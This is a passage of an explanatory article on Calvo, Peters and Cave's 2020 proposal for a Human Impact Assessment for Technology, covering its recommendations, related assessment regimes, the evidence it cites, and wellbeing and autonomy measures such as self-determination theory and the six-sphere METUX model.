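# Calvo, Peters and Cave's Proposal for a Human Impact Assessment for Technology

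## What the 2020 article proposes

The Human Impact Assessment for Technology (HIAT) is a proposed way of assessing how artificial intelligence and other digital systems affect people. Two design researchers and a philosopher put it forward in February 2020, in a three-page article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They took the idea from environmental impact assessment, a study that most countries require before a developer builds something like a dam or a motorway. HIAT would cover software's effects on people's health, wellbeing, privacy and autonomy, and on democracy.

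### Impact assessment and its main kinds

An impact assessment is a structured study of what a proposed action would do to people and their surroundings, done while there is still time to change or drop the action. The field's professional body, the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it. This definition is demanding because if teenagers sleep badly after a new social network reaches their school, an assessor still has to work out how they would have slept without it.

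Environmental impact assessment (EIA) examines how a project would affect the natural environment. Almost every country now legally requires it, according to the World Health Organization's *Health impact assessment (HIA) methods*. Social impact assessment covers the intended and unintended social consequences of policies, plans and projects. IAIA's *Social Impact Assessment* defines it to include managing those consequences as well as analysing them. Health impact assessment gives decision-makers evidence about how a proposal would affect a population's health, which environmental assessments typically leave out, according to the World Health Organization.

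Three other kinds of impact assessment are more recent or were applied to technology later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it handles personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) examines an automated decision system, such as software that scores defendants or assigns school places. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) uses internationally recognised human rights as its standard. For businesses, the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Guidance on human rights impact assessment of digital activities* (2020) defines it as a process for identifying, understanding, assessing and addressing the harm a company's activities do to people's enjoyment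 of their rights.

### The comment and its authors

Calvo, Peters and Cave published their proposal, *Advancing impact assessment for intelligent systems*, online on 3 February 2020. It is a comment, the format journals use for short opinion pieces, and has fifteen references. It reports no experiment, survey or trial of the method it recommends.

Rafael Calvo is a professor in the Dyson School of Design Engineering at Imperial College London. He works on systems that support wellbeing in mental health, medicine and education, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Rafael Calvo* page. Dorian Peters has a doctorate in design and specialises in design for health, wellbeing and autonomy, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Dorian Peters* page. Stephen Cave has a doctorate in philosophy and spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office before returning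 to academia, according to the Leverhulme Centre's *Stephen Cave* page. All three listed the Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge institute that studies AI, as an affiliation, and Calvo and Peters also listed Imperial. The Leverhulme Trust funded the work.

Calvo and colleagues start from harms they regard as already visible: the manipulation of emotions, attention and voting; interactions built to deceive or coerce; bias in legal, educational and employment decisions; and damage to health and wellbeing. They cite earlier work for each, including a 61-million-person experiment on social influence and political mobilisation, and a study in which Facebook use predicted declines in young adults' subjective wellbeing. They do not weigh this literature, but use it to establish that software causes harms that nobody is systematically counting.

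HIAT aims to "predict and evaluate the impact that new digital technologies have on all stakeholders". An assessor would forecast a technology's effects before release and then check what happened. "All stakeholders" includes everyone the system affects, not only customers, as well as society as a whole. The assessment covers psychological and social effects, and the comment lists health, wellbeing "and values such as privacy, autonomy and democracy" as the things at risk. A team that surveyed only its own users could miss harm to democracy, because a recommendation system could damage an election while leaving each of its users content.

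Calvo, Peters and Cave concluded that existing assessments would not work for intelligent systems, because these differ from roads and factories in five respects, including how quickly they change after release. They wanted one framework broad enough for every use of intelligent technology.

### The five recommendations

The comment offers "practical recommendations for developing a first version of a HIAT". The authors address these to whoever writes the method and work through no example. To see what they would require of a product team, suppose a company is building a tutoring app that chooses exercises for schoolchildren and adjusts to their answers.

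The team would begin with an existing ethical framework and organise both the assessment and the report around it. Calvo and colleagues suggest the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. The company would have to write something under each heading, so it could not report only on the values where the app does well. The team would still have to decide how much lost privacy is too much, and what to do when a change that helps pupils learn also requires more data about them.

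The next step is to measure impacts, for which the comment recommends social science methods, such as the measures of autonomy and wellbeing that psychologists have developed. For the tutoring app, this might mean questionnaires and interviews in which children report whether they do the exercises willingly or because the app nags them. Given IAIA's definition of an impact, the assessment should also include a comparison group of pupils without the app, since wellbeing may drop over a school term for reasons unrelated to the software. The comment does not discuss study design.

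The article also proposes that a HIAT include existing assessments, such as the AIA and the DPIA, where the context calls for them. An app that builds profiles of children, for example, could well need a DPIA anyway. Under the GDPR, a DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures against those risks. The team would insert the DPIA into the HIAT instead of doing the privacy work twice. If an education authority later used the app's scores to allocate places in selective classes, the HIAT would include an AIA too. The HIAT would add what these assessments leave out, chiefly psychological and social effects.

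The fourth recommendation is to require compliance with related technical standards, such as those that the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, was then drafting. Checking a product against a published standard is the most familiar kind of work for the company. Much of the text of these standards had not been written in February 2020, so the authors added "as they emerge". They did not name the body that would require compliance.

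Last, the team would gather input from all stakeholders, including a diverse and representative sample of end-users. Pupils in well-equipped suburban schools alone would not be enough. Stakeholders also include teachers whose lessons the app reshapes, parents, and arguably classmates who do not use it. The comment gives sampling criteria only for end-users, although people affected by a system they never chose to use are usually harder to find. It also gives no guidance on what the company should do with the objections it collects.

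### The contrast with AI Now's assessment

The comment most closely resembles *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report from the AI Now Institute in New York. The report sets out a procedure, the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), for public agencies that use automated decision systems. Calvo and colleagues write that an agency conducts an AIA at procurement, when it is deciding whether to buy a system. They propose that HIAT instead be part of design and development from the early stages and involve the people who make the technology.

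Assessment during development is useful because by the time a police department or a school board sees a product, its makers have already chosen the training data and decided what the system should optimise. A buyer who finds a problem can refuse the product or negotiate changes, but a development team that finds the same problem in the first month can build something else.

The phrase "at the time of procurement" describes AI Now's proposal too narrowly, though. Reisman and colleagues do put much of the work before acquisition. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system, discloses the systems it has or plans to acquire, assesses their likely effects on fairness, justice and due process, and sets out how outside researchers will get access. A public comment period follows. But they also want agencies to assess systems already in use and systems that arrive without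 a purchase, such as the analytics platform that Palantir gave to the New Orleans police. Because the platform was free, it was less visible to the city council. Researchers would have continuing access after deployment, beginning within about six months, and agencies would renew each assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

Both proposals extend well past a single moment, so the remaining difference is who does the assessing and for whom. AI Now's assessor is a public body with duties to the people it governs. Members of the public who think an assessment is inadequate can go to an oversight body or to court, and can try to stop the agency from using the system. Reisman and colleagues expected that without such oversight the assessment could become a box-ticking exercise, and they worried that in-house auditors might come to share the interests of those they audit. Moving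 the assessment into the company brings it closer to the decisions that matter but further from anyone with the standing to object. The comment asks makers to consult stakeholders but gives them no way to contest the result.

HIAT is also not the only assessment that starts early. The comment mentions in passing a "scorecard tool" from the Canadian government. Federal departments complete the current version, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, at the beginning of a project's design phase and again before the system goes into production.

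### What the comment leaves open

The Canadian tool also shows how much a working assessment has to specify. It consists of 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers give a raw score of up to 169. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage, places the system in one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. For example, a project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III, high impact; the 15% deduction would lower it to 48%, in Level II. The arithmetic is debatable, but a department knows what it has to do, and because it must publish the final results, outsiders can check whether it did.

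Calvo and colleagues settle none of this for HIAT:

- They give no step-by-step procedure. Health impact assessment, by comparison, has recognised stages that run from screening and scoping through appraisal and reporting to monitoring.
- They set no threshold. Nothing separates a product that needs a full assessment from one that needs a brief look or none, and no finding is bad enough to stop a release.
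- They name no assessor. Makers are to be involved, which leaves open whether they do the work themselves, commission it or submit to it.
- They include no duty to publish the report.
- They attach no penalty to doing the assessment badly or skipping it.

The assessment's effect on a company would depend on the points the article leaves open, though a finished procedure is too much to expect from three pages of recommendations for a first version. Two firms could follow all five recommendations and truthfully say they had carried out a HIAT, even if their documents could not be compared and neither firm showed them to anyone. Such gaps were common at the time. Watkins and colleagues (2021) observed in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that proposals for algorithmic assessment disagreed about what counts as an assessment or an impact and about who gets to decide, and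 that no single version had yet won institutional backing.

The accepted manuscript discusses environmental, health, social, algorithmic and data protection impact assessment, but never mentions human rights impact assessment. This omission is harder to attribute to the article's length. Calvo, Peters and Cave almost certainly knew of human rights impact assessment, since they quote an AI Now report that lists human rights among the fields from which it drew its method.

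### The press release

Imperial College London announced a firmer proposal than the one in the manuscript. In *As humanity’s relationship with AI grows, experts call for protective framework*, Brogan described HIAT as an international "new regulatory framework" with which governments could minimise the unintended consequences of technology. The manuscript partly supports this description. In its closing paragraphs, Calvo, Peters and Cave respond to the complaint that regulation slows innovation by arguing that pharmaceutical companies innovate under strict rules and would enjoy little trust without them. (They cite no evidence there that impact assessments increase trust.) But they never say that governments should make HIAT compulsory, and they describe it mainly as part of how engineers design things.

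Brogan also attributed to the comment three sets of questions that do not appear in the accepted manuscript. The first is about AI assistants that phone restaurants in a realistic human voice, including whether the person who answers must be told that the caller is a machine and who consents to storing the conversation. The second is about the black boxes that some drivers fit to their cars so that insurers can price their premiums, and how to stop records of where and when people drive from being sold on. The third is about police body cameras and facial recognition, and who has access to the footage. According to the release, an assessment should also consider who is responsible for managing data and who is responsible when things go wrong. Neither question is among the five recommendations.

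The examples are good, and they improve on the original in one respect. The restaurant worker who picks up the phone is not an end-user, which shows why "all stakeholders" has to mean more than customers. But the examples also shift the proposal's emphasis towards privacy and consent, which data protection law already partly covers, and away from the psychological effects that distinguish HIAT.

Journalists took up the regulatory framing. The Next Web used it in the headline *Scientists propose new regulatory framework to make AI safer* (26 February 2020), although the story accurately reports four of the five recommendations and omits only the consultation of stakeholders. A brief notice on a policy website, *British researchers argue for “advancing impact assessment for intelligent systems”*, kept closer to Calvo, Peters and Cave's article. It called the article a "short comment" and did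 not mention a regulatory framework.

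## The argument from environmental impact assessment

Calvo, Peters and Cave published their comment in the fiftieth-anniversary year of environmental impact assessment (EIA), and much of their case for HIAT rests on that precedent. They never set the argument out formally. Written as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Data-driven industry harms people as a by-product of its ordinary work, much as factories pollute rivers.
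2. Harm to people is difficult to model and predict, as harm to the environment is.
3. EIA made engineering more socially responsible.
4. A similar process would therefore do the same for AI, and people would have more reason to trust the industry.

The central analogy concerns resources and waste. An EIA weighs a project's benefits against the resources it uses up, such as fossil fuels, and the pollutants it unintentionally produces, such as chemical run-off. In data industries, Calvo and colleagues argue, human activity is both the resource and the product, and the ill-being of individuals or societies is the potential waste. For a free video app, the resource is what people watch and for how long, and the product is a chance to change what they do next, which the company sells to advertisers. If viewers lose sleep, that is waste the company's accounts don't record.

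The analogy explains why a company might overlook such harms, but it is less help to an assessor trying to recognise them. An assessor can judge that mercury harms a river without considering preferences, but the same effect on people can be a harm or a service depending on whether they wanted it. For example, a running app and a gambling app both change their users' habits. Calvo and colleagues recognise part of this difference. They call nature an "involuntary recruit" with no voice of its own, whereas democratic principle gives people a say in actions that affect them.

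### The evidence for human by-products

Three of the studies that Calvo and colleagues cite for these harms took their measurements from Facebook users.

Calvo, Peters and Cave cite Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, on the manipulation of emotions. The experiment covered 689,003 Facebook users for one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some of their friends' posts containing positive words from one group, and some containing negative words from another. It hid a similar share of posts at random from control groups. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand than their controls, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. All the effects were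 tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations.

Word counts are also an indirect measure of mood, since people may match the tone of a conversation without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues replied that mimicry alone could not explain why hiding negative posts led people to use more positive words, but these crossover effects were the smallest they found. The experiment itself may be the more obvious wrong, since Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

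The citation for voting is Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had reported voting. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw no message (standard error 0.17). The message without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout. Bond and colleagues estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 extra votes, 280,000 of them indirectly, through close friends of the people who saw the message. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017),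 in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting.

Calvo and colleagues list this study under the manipulation of voting, which is an odd description of a message that urged everyone to vote. But the study does show that a platform can affect turnout. A platform that showed the message only to one party's likely supporters could tip a close election, and Bond and colleagues point out that George Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes.

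*Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2013) is the only one of the three for which researchers asked people how they felt. They texted 82 people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with an average age of 19.5, five times a day for two weeks. Each text asked how the person felt and how much they had used Facebook since the last one, both on 100-point scales. Each extra point of use predicted feeling 0.08 points worse, so going from no use to the maximum would predict a drop of 8 points. Heavier users also ended the two weeks less satisfied with their lives than their starting scores would suggest (standardised coefficient −0.12). Average life satisfaction in the sample rose slightly, from 4.96 to 5.13, so the "declines" in the title describe heavier users compared with lighter ones.

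Kross and colleagues did not assign anyone to use or avoid Facebook, and they say that only experiments could establish cause. Later evidence counts against a large effect on everyone. *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* reports that average daily use among people aged 13 to 34 rose from 4% to 70% between 2008 and 2019, while life satisfaction stayed fairly stable. Facebook could still have harmed a minority without a visible change in national averages.

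The premise about by-products therefore holds in a weaker form than the comment suggests. Software changes what people write and whether they vote, but these three studies provide little evidence about lasting damage to wellbeing. They also show a practical problem for HIAT. A study needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Most companies, unlike Facebook, cannot easily find that many people. Facebook employees co-wrote the papers on both experiments, so outsiders learned about these effects only because the company took part in measuring them.

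### Prediction and the five differences

The same studies better support the claim that human effects are hard to predict. Before the emotion experiment, some researchers had suggested that reading about friends' happiness would depress people by inviting comparison, but the results suggested the opposite. Few designers would have predicted that a handful of small photographs would determine whether the voting experiment had any effect.

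But if effects are this hard to foresee, an assessment made before release will miss many of them. Calvo and colleagues concede this and list it among five differences between intelligent systems and the projects that existing assessments cover.

They first point out that these systems are dynamic. Software changes with every update and a learning system changes as it takes in data, whereas a road stays roughly as it was built, so an assessment of software may soon describe a version nobody uses. The systems also differ in scale, since traditional assessments cover a community or region and software crosses borders. An assessor can list the villages below a dam but would struggle to list the households a chatbot will reach.

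Because prediction is less reliable, a HIAT would have to depend more on evaluating a system in use and improving it in response, a difference Calvo, Peters and Cave call responsiveness. This is easier with software than with a dam, because a company can withdraw a harmful feature overnight. They also repeat that people are the resource, because many systems mine human data, extract attention and use both to change behaviour. The last difference is in practice and training. Impact assessment is standard in physical engineering, but software developers have no equivalent in their training, and a HIAT would have to fit their short cycles and frequent releases.

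Constant change is probably the biggest problem for the analogy. An EIA influences a project most when an authority is about to decide whether to approve it. Software that changes every week has no such decision point unless someone creates one, and someone also has to decide which updates are big enough to reopen the assessment.

### The Responsible Design Process

Two weeks after the comment appeared, Peters and Calvo published a more detailed method with Karina Vold and Diana Robinson. Peters, Vold and colleagues (2020), in *Responsible AI*, call it the Responsible Design Process. They took a standard diagram of how design teams work, from the UK's Design Council, and added work on wellbeing and ethics to each phase:

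- In the research phase, the team studies the people whom the technology will serve or otherwise affect.
- In the insights phase, it goes through the findings for likely harms, biases and ethical tensions.
- In the ideation phase, it uses concepts from psychology and ethics to frame the search for solutions.
- In the prototype phase, it works out with stakeholders what good and bad effects each design might have.
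- After launch, it evaluates what the product does to users and to the people around them, including families, communities and society.

The method adds an evaluation after launch to the standard diagram. This evaluation addresses the concern about systems that change and surprise their makers. Developers already go through the other phases, so the method also suits their working habits. It does less to address the concern about scale, and Peters and colleagues say that effects on society are the hardest to assess. They expect the process to reduce risks but don't promise a harmless product. They also expect it to leave a record of the values and reasons behind each decision, which could help the public understand the decision later if the company shares the record.

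They illustrate the approach with their work for a health technology company, which asked them to examine the ethical tensions around a text-based programme in which professional therapists treat depression and anxiety. The team reviewed the literature and made ten recommendations, grouped under respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, justice and explicability (whether people can understand a system and hold someone to account for it).

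Several of the problems they found would not have come up in a survey of patients. Employees who label therapy conversations to train the software have to read distressing material, and may need training to cope with it. Therapists who rely on software to analyse a patient's problems could lose the skill of doing it themselves. A system trained mostly on data from affluent university students would work best for them. Some findings were more mundane, such as people's worry that others might see an app with "mood" or "mental health" in its name on their phones.

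This is useful work, and the point about the people who label data is easy to miss. However, the review was part of the research phase and covered a type of product, not the company's own programme. It shows that experts can find plausible problems early, but not whether a company would act on them or find the rest after launch.

### EIA's record and its narrowing in US law

Calvo and colleagues write that mining, agriculture and civil engineering have used impact assessments successfully, but they cite no study of the results. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins and colleagues cite less encouraging research. They use Serge Taylor's classic study to show how the American process eases development projects through, although it was originally meant to balance competing interests. They also cite Michael Goldman's 2005 book on the World Bank, which describes environmental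 assessment as a way of "greenwashing" exploitative projects. But they note that public comments can change an agency's course, and that the debates before construction give opponents a place to object. None of this shows how often an assessment changes a decision.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects and consider less damaging alternatives, but an agency that has done so properly may still approve a harmful project. The Supreme Court restated this rule on 29 May 2025 in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. It called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

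The decision also narrowed what an assessment has to contain. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held 8–0 that judges owe agencies substantial deference in these cases, and that the agency did not have to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects separate in time or place from the railway. The law firm Perkins Coie noted in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* that a defective assessment does not necessarily suspend the approval while the agency redoes the work.

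Commentators disagreed about the ruling. Legal Planet's *The Outcome of the Seven Counties Case* (2025) complained that the opinion contains little about the role Congress designed for NEPA in forcing agencies to consider the environment. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the ruling, arguing that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects. That complaint is some evidence that EIA changed outcomes. If it is right, much of the effect came from opponents' power to challenge bad assessments in court, which HIAT does not give them.

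The executive branch has also cut back the rules. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the White House Council on Environmental Quality finalized the removal of all its regulations on how agencies should carry out NEPA. Each agency's own procedures are now the main framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under the council's non-binding guidance from September 2025, agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

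Congress then went further with a bill that limits the scope and length of NEPA reviews and the duration of lawsuits. The Senate passed it 62–33 in November 2026, as Geman (2026) reported in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*. The House approved it 249–176 on 1 December and sent it to President Trump. The bill would set deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026).

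These changes apply to one country, and other countries' assessments have their own rules. The limits on scope are the most worrying part for HIAT, because many of the effects that concern Calvo and colleagues are distant in time and place from the product that causes them. If an assessment of a recommendation system stopped at the "action at hand", its maker could leave out the system's effects on an election. Calvo and colleagues expected conflict between industry and regulators, which they listed among the lessons of EIA's first fifty years, but they did not discuss how a new assessment could survive it.

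### Trust and the comparison with medicines

Calvo and colleagues base their claim about trust on a comparison with the strictly regulated pharmaceutical industry. Regulation plausibly makes people trust medicines, but a drug company needs more than an assessment. It has to test a new medicine in trials and submit the results to a regulator, which can block its sale. Few patients read trial reports, and they probably trust a medicine because someone independent of the company read the results and could have refused to approve it.

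If so, the example is a better argument for licensing AI systems than for HIAT, which involves no approval. A company that assesses its own product and publishes a favourable report may win some trust without making the product any safer. Peters and colleagues quote a similar warning about digital health, that people should not mistake the minimum requirements to put a product on the market for rigorous testing or proof that it works.

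### Who decides what counts as an impact

Watkins and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even to a compulsory assessment with an independent regulator. They distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which an assessment defines and measures in place of harms. A planner can calculate a development's effect on a city's tax base more easily than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community, so the report is more likely to include the tax base. Choosing what to measure puts some people's concerns ahead of others', and the impacts measured can differ greatly from the harm that prompted the assessment.

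HIAT is open to this objection because it relies on measures of subjective experience. Suppose the company with the tutoring app asks pupils how they feel while using it, and the scores go up. But pupils whom the app keeps on easy exercises lose confidence in class. Because the company doesn't survey pupils there, its report is accurate but leaves out this harm.

Calvo and colleagues have a partial answer. They want input from all stakeholders, and a teacher might well notice what the questionnaire missed. They also argue that measuring impacts makes people's values explicit, which gives people a platform for defending them. The fixed headings of an existing ethical framework would also help.

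Watkins and colleagues doubt that participation is enough. They write that consultation can become a performance of concern and can gloss over differences in power between the people consulted. It can also expose a vulnerable community's weaknesses to people who would exploit them. Calvo and colleagues want consultation "to inform the assessment", which could mean letting people choose what to measure or only collecting their answers. Parents would have some protection against a misleading report if they could add confidence in class to the list of measures, but very little if they could only fill in the company's questionnaire.

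## Measuring effects on wellbeing and autonomy

Even if parents and pupils help choose what to measure, someone still has to turn a worry about a product into questions people can answer. Calvo and colleagues note that environmental impact assessment deals with physical effects, whereas the most important effects of intelligent systems are often on people's subjective experience. They name two existing kinds of measure, the national surveys behind the World Happiness Report and psychologists' questionnaires on autonomy and wellbeing. The national surveys are of little use for judging a single product.

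### National surveys

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by people's answers to one question, the Cantril ladder. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they are on now. The rankings use nationally representative samples from nearly 150 countries, according to Gallup's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026).

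Respondents decide for themselves what makes a good life, so their answers reflect everything from health to housing. This breadth is useful to a government but hides the effect of any one app. Suppose 5% of a country's adults use a chatbot that lowers each user's answer by half a point, a serious harm. The national average would fall by 0.025 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 0.12 points, so it would miss the harm.

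Even much bigger changes in wellbeing are hard to trace to a cause. IISD's *Heavy social media use tanks youths' well-being* (2026) reports that life evaluations among people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell by almost one point over a decade, while the average for young people elsewhere rose. Social media is a plausible cause, but the World Happiness Report (2026) found that, among pupils surveyed in 47 countries, the gain in life satisfaction from low to high school belonging was six times the gain from high to low social media use. Neither figure is specific to a particular platform.

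An assessor could ask a product's users the same kind of question, as Kross and colleagues did with Facebook. This excludes the non-users who dilute the average, but users' answers may still reflect many things in their lives besides the product.

### Self-determination theory and its questionnaires

An assessor can ask narrower questions by using self-determination theory (SDT), which holds that wellbeing depends on satisfying three psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling able and effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, explain that a need is basic in this theory if satisfying it is rewarding in itself and helps people flourish, frustrating it makes them feel worse, and this holds across cultures and ages. They exclude popularity, for example, because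 they think people want it for the relatedness and competence it brings.

Researchers measure the needs by asking people to rate short statements. In one questionnaire about exercise, people rate sentences such as "I feel free to do physical activity in my own way" from 1 (false) to 6 (true), and their ratings are averaged for each need. The statements can be about a button, an activity or a whole life, so a company can use them to compare two versions of a product. Peters and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played an exercise game with an autonomy-enhancing feature switched on or off. The feature affected how much they enjoyed the game, how highly they rated it and how much they wanted to play again, and their sense of autonomy accounted for these effects. A development team could run a similar test before releasing a product.

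The research behind SDT is extensive, and one analysis of its use in health combined 184 studies. Some of the people recommending it for technology have disclosed commercial interests. Richard Ryan, one of the theory's founders, co-founded a firm that sells motivation consulting and assessment, and Calvo and Peters have been paid to train Google in wellbeing-supportive design.

### What the authors mean by autonomy

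*Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, a 2020 book chapter by Calvo, Peters, Vold and Ryan, gives a working definition of autonomy for people using technology. A person acts autonomously if they act willingly, endorse what they are doing, feel no pressure or compulsion, and nobody deceives or deliberately misinforms them. The pressure can be internal, as when someone keeps checking social media for fear of missing out. Calvo and colleagues say the definition is not complete or sufficient for putting autonomy into practice in AI systems.

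Autonomy is different from independence. A driver who gladly lets a navigation app choose the route depends on the app but is still autonomous. If a clinic closes its phone line and makes a patient manage her own bookings online, she becomes more independent against her will.

Having many options does not necessarily make someone autonomous. A video service may hold more videos than anyone could watch, but it has to choose a few to show, and Calvo and colleagues argue that this choice inevitably imposes something on the viewer. Someone with only one option may still be autonomous, because they may take it willingly.

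### The six spheres

A person can feel free while using an app and trapped by the habit of using it. To keep such effects apart, Peters, Calvo and Ryan built a model called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience). It has six spheres in which a technology can satisfy or frustrate the three needs:

- Adoption covers why someone starts using the technology.
- The interface is the buttons, menus and settings.
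- Tasks are the separate things a person does with it, such as counting steps.
- Behaviour is the larger activity that the tasks serve, such as exercise.
- Life is the effect on the person's life as a whole.
- Society includes everyone else, including people who never use the technology.

Players of a video game may feel skilled and free during play, and so give its interface and tasks high scores. But if they play so compulsively that they neglect work and family, the game lowers their autonomy in life as a whole. A company that surveyed players only about the game would miss this loss and report a success.

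In the 2020 chapter, Calvo and colleagues apply the spheres to YouTube and its recommender system, the software that chooses which videos to suggest. The table lists their main observations about the service at the time.

| Sphere | What supports autonomy | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Most people come for entertainment or to learn, because they want to | Video makers may feel they have to publish there because YouTube dominates the market |
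| Interface | Viewers can jump back ten seconds, skip ads and adjust the data behind their recommendations | The next video plays automatically unless viewers turn this off, and they cannot skip the start of an ad |
| Tasks | Searching, subscribing and "liking" let viewers shape what they see | Misleading headlines draw viewers into videos they did not intend to watch, and recommendations narrow the choice |
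| Behaviour | People can teach themselves, or share their own work | Features that hold attention encourage overuse, and some "educational" videos mislead |
| Life | One person takes up yoga, and another earns a living from videos | Some people cannot stop watching, and a vulnerable teenager can easily find videos promoting anorexia |
| Society | People find others like themselves and organise | Disinformation spreads quickly and can influence politics |

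The spheres also affect one another. Calvo and colleagues describe a student who opens YouTube to watch a lecture, notices a recommended video and forgets about the lecture. The student's behaviour has changed from studying to something unplanned, yet there is no problem at the interface and little at the level of the task, because the controls worked well and the student chose to click.

Their main example involves a viewer who "likes" a slightly bigoted YouTube video. The system is designed to increase engagement, so it suggests similar videos, some of them more extreme. Each has thousands of likes, but mainly from people the system had predicted would enjoy it. The viewer concludes that a marginal opinion is common. If they then upload a similar video, the system shows it to a receptive audience, whose praise confirms the impression. The results may also affect people who never use YouTube.

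This mechanism is plausible, though Calvo and colleagues surveyed no viewers and give no figures for how often it happens. They filled in the spheres by reasoning, which is a sensible way to decide what to measure. Questionnaires cover most of the spheres, but for society they propose sociological research and consultation with the people affected. They offer no rule for combining the results into a verdict, so an assessor would have to decide whether good controls make up for a few people's compulsive use.

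### Fitness trackers and AI assistants

The chapter's best worked example of such measurement concerns a simpler product, the Fitbit wristband. In *The Motivational Impact of Wearable Healthy Lifestyle Technologies*, Kerner and Goodyear (2017) gave Fitbits to 84 pupils aged 13 and 14 at two British schools. The pupils filled in questionnaires about physical activity before they received the wristbands and again after eight weeks. Satisfaction of all three needs fell, although Kerner and Goodyear had expected it to rise. On the six-point scale, average autonomy dropped from 5.19 to 4.79, competence from 5.03 to 4.86, and relatedness from 4.52 to 4.25. The time between the two tests accounted for about 14% of the variation in autonomy within pupils (η² = 0.14), which is conventionally considered a large effect.

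Nine focus groups suggested why. Pupils felt they had to reach the preset target of 10,000 steps and beat their friends. One described walking up and down a corridor before bed to avoid losing. The app let pupils change the target, but they said little about doing so, which fits the point that having options is not enough to make people autonomous. Many also grew bored after about four weeks.

The drop in autonomy was 0.46 standard deviations of the pupils' first scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, a study would need about 75 people in each of two groups, compared with 39,000 per group for the effects in Facebook's emotion experiment. This is encouraging for HIAT, since an ordinary company can recruit 150 people.

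Kerner and Goodyear's study had no comparison group, and the pupils started near the top of the scale, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. Calvo and colleagues cite the study as a sign that trackers may reduce autonomy in life overall, but the pupils answered questions about physical activity, which belongs to the behaviour sphere.

Other studies of trackers have mixed results. In *Health wearables in adolescents*, pupils' autonomous motivation fell after they wore a Fitbit, though the drop was not statistically significant. They did significantly less moderate to vigorous exercise, yet became more satisfied with their bodies. The paper also cites a study of 42 adults who enjoyed exercise more after eight weeks with a different tracker. A single average across all users could hide differences like these.

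Comparable evidence about AI is thin. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of how AI affects wellbeing, defined broadly enough to include income and employment. It classed 54% of them as conceptual and only 28% as quantitative, and found that hardly any dealt with subjective wellbeing. Its database searches ended in December 2024, so it will have missed most of the recent work on chatbots.

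Weng, Mi and colleagues (2026) used self-determination theory (SDT) to compare ways of working with AI. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, they ran two online experiments in China on "eudaimonic" wellbeing, the sense of realising one's potential and living with purpose. They randomly assigned people to read one of three scenarios, in which the human made the decisions, the AI made them, or the two worked together and the human had the final say.

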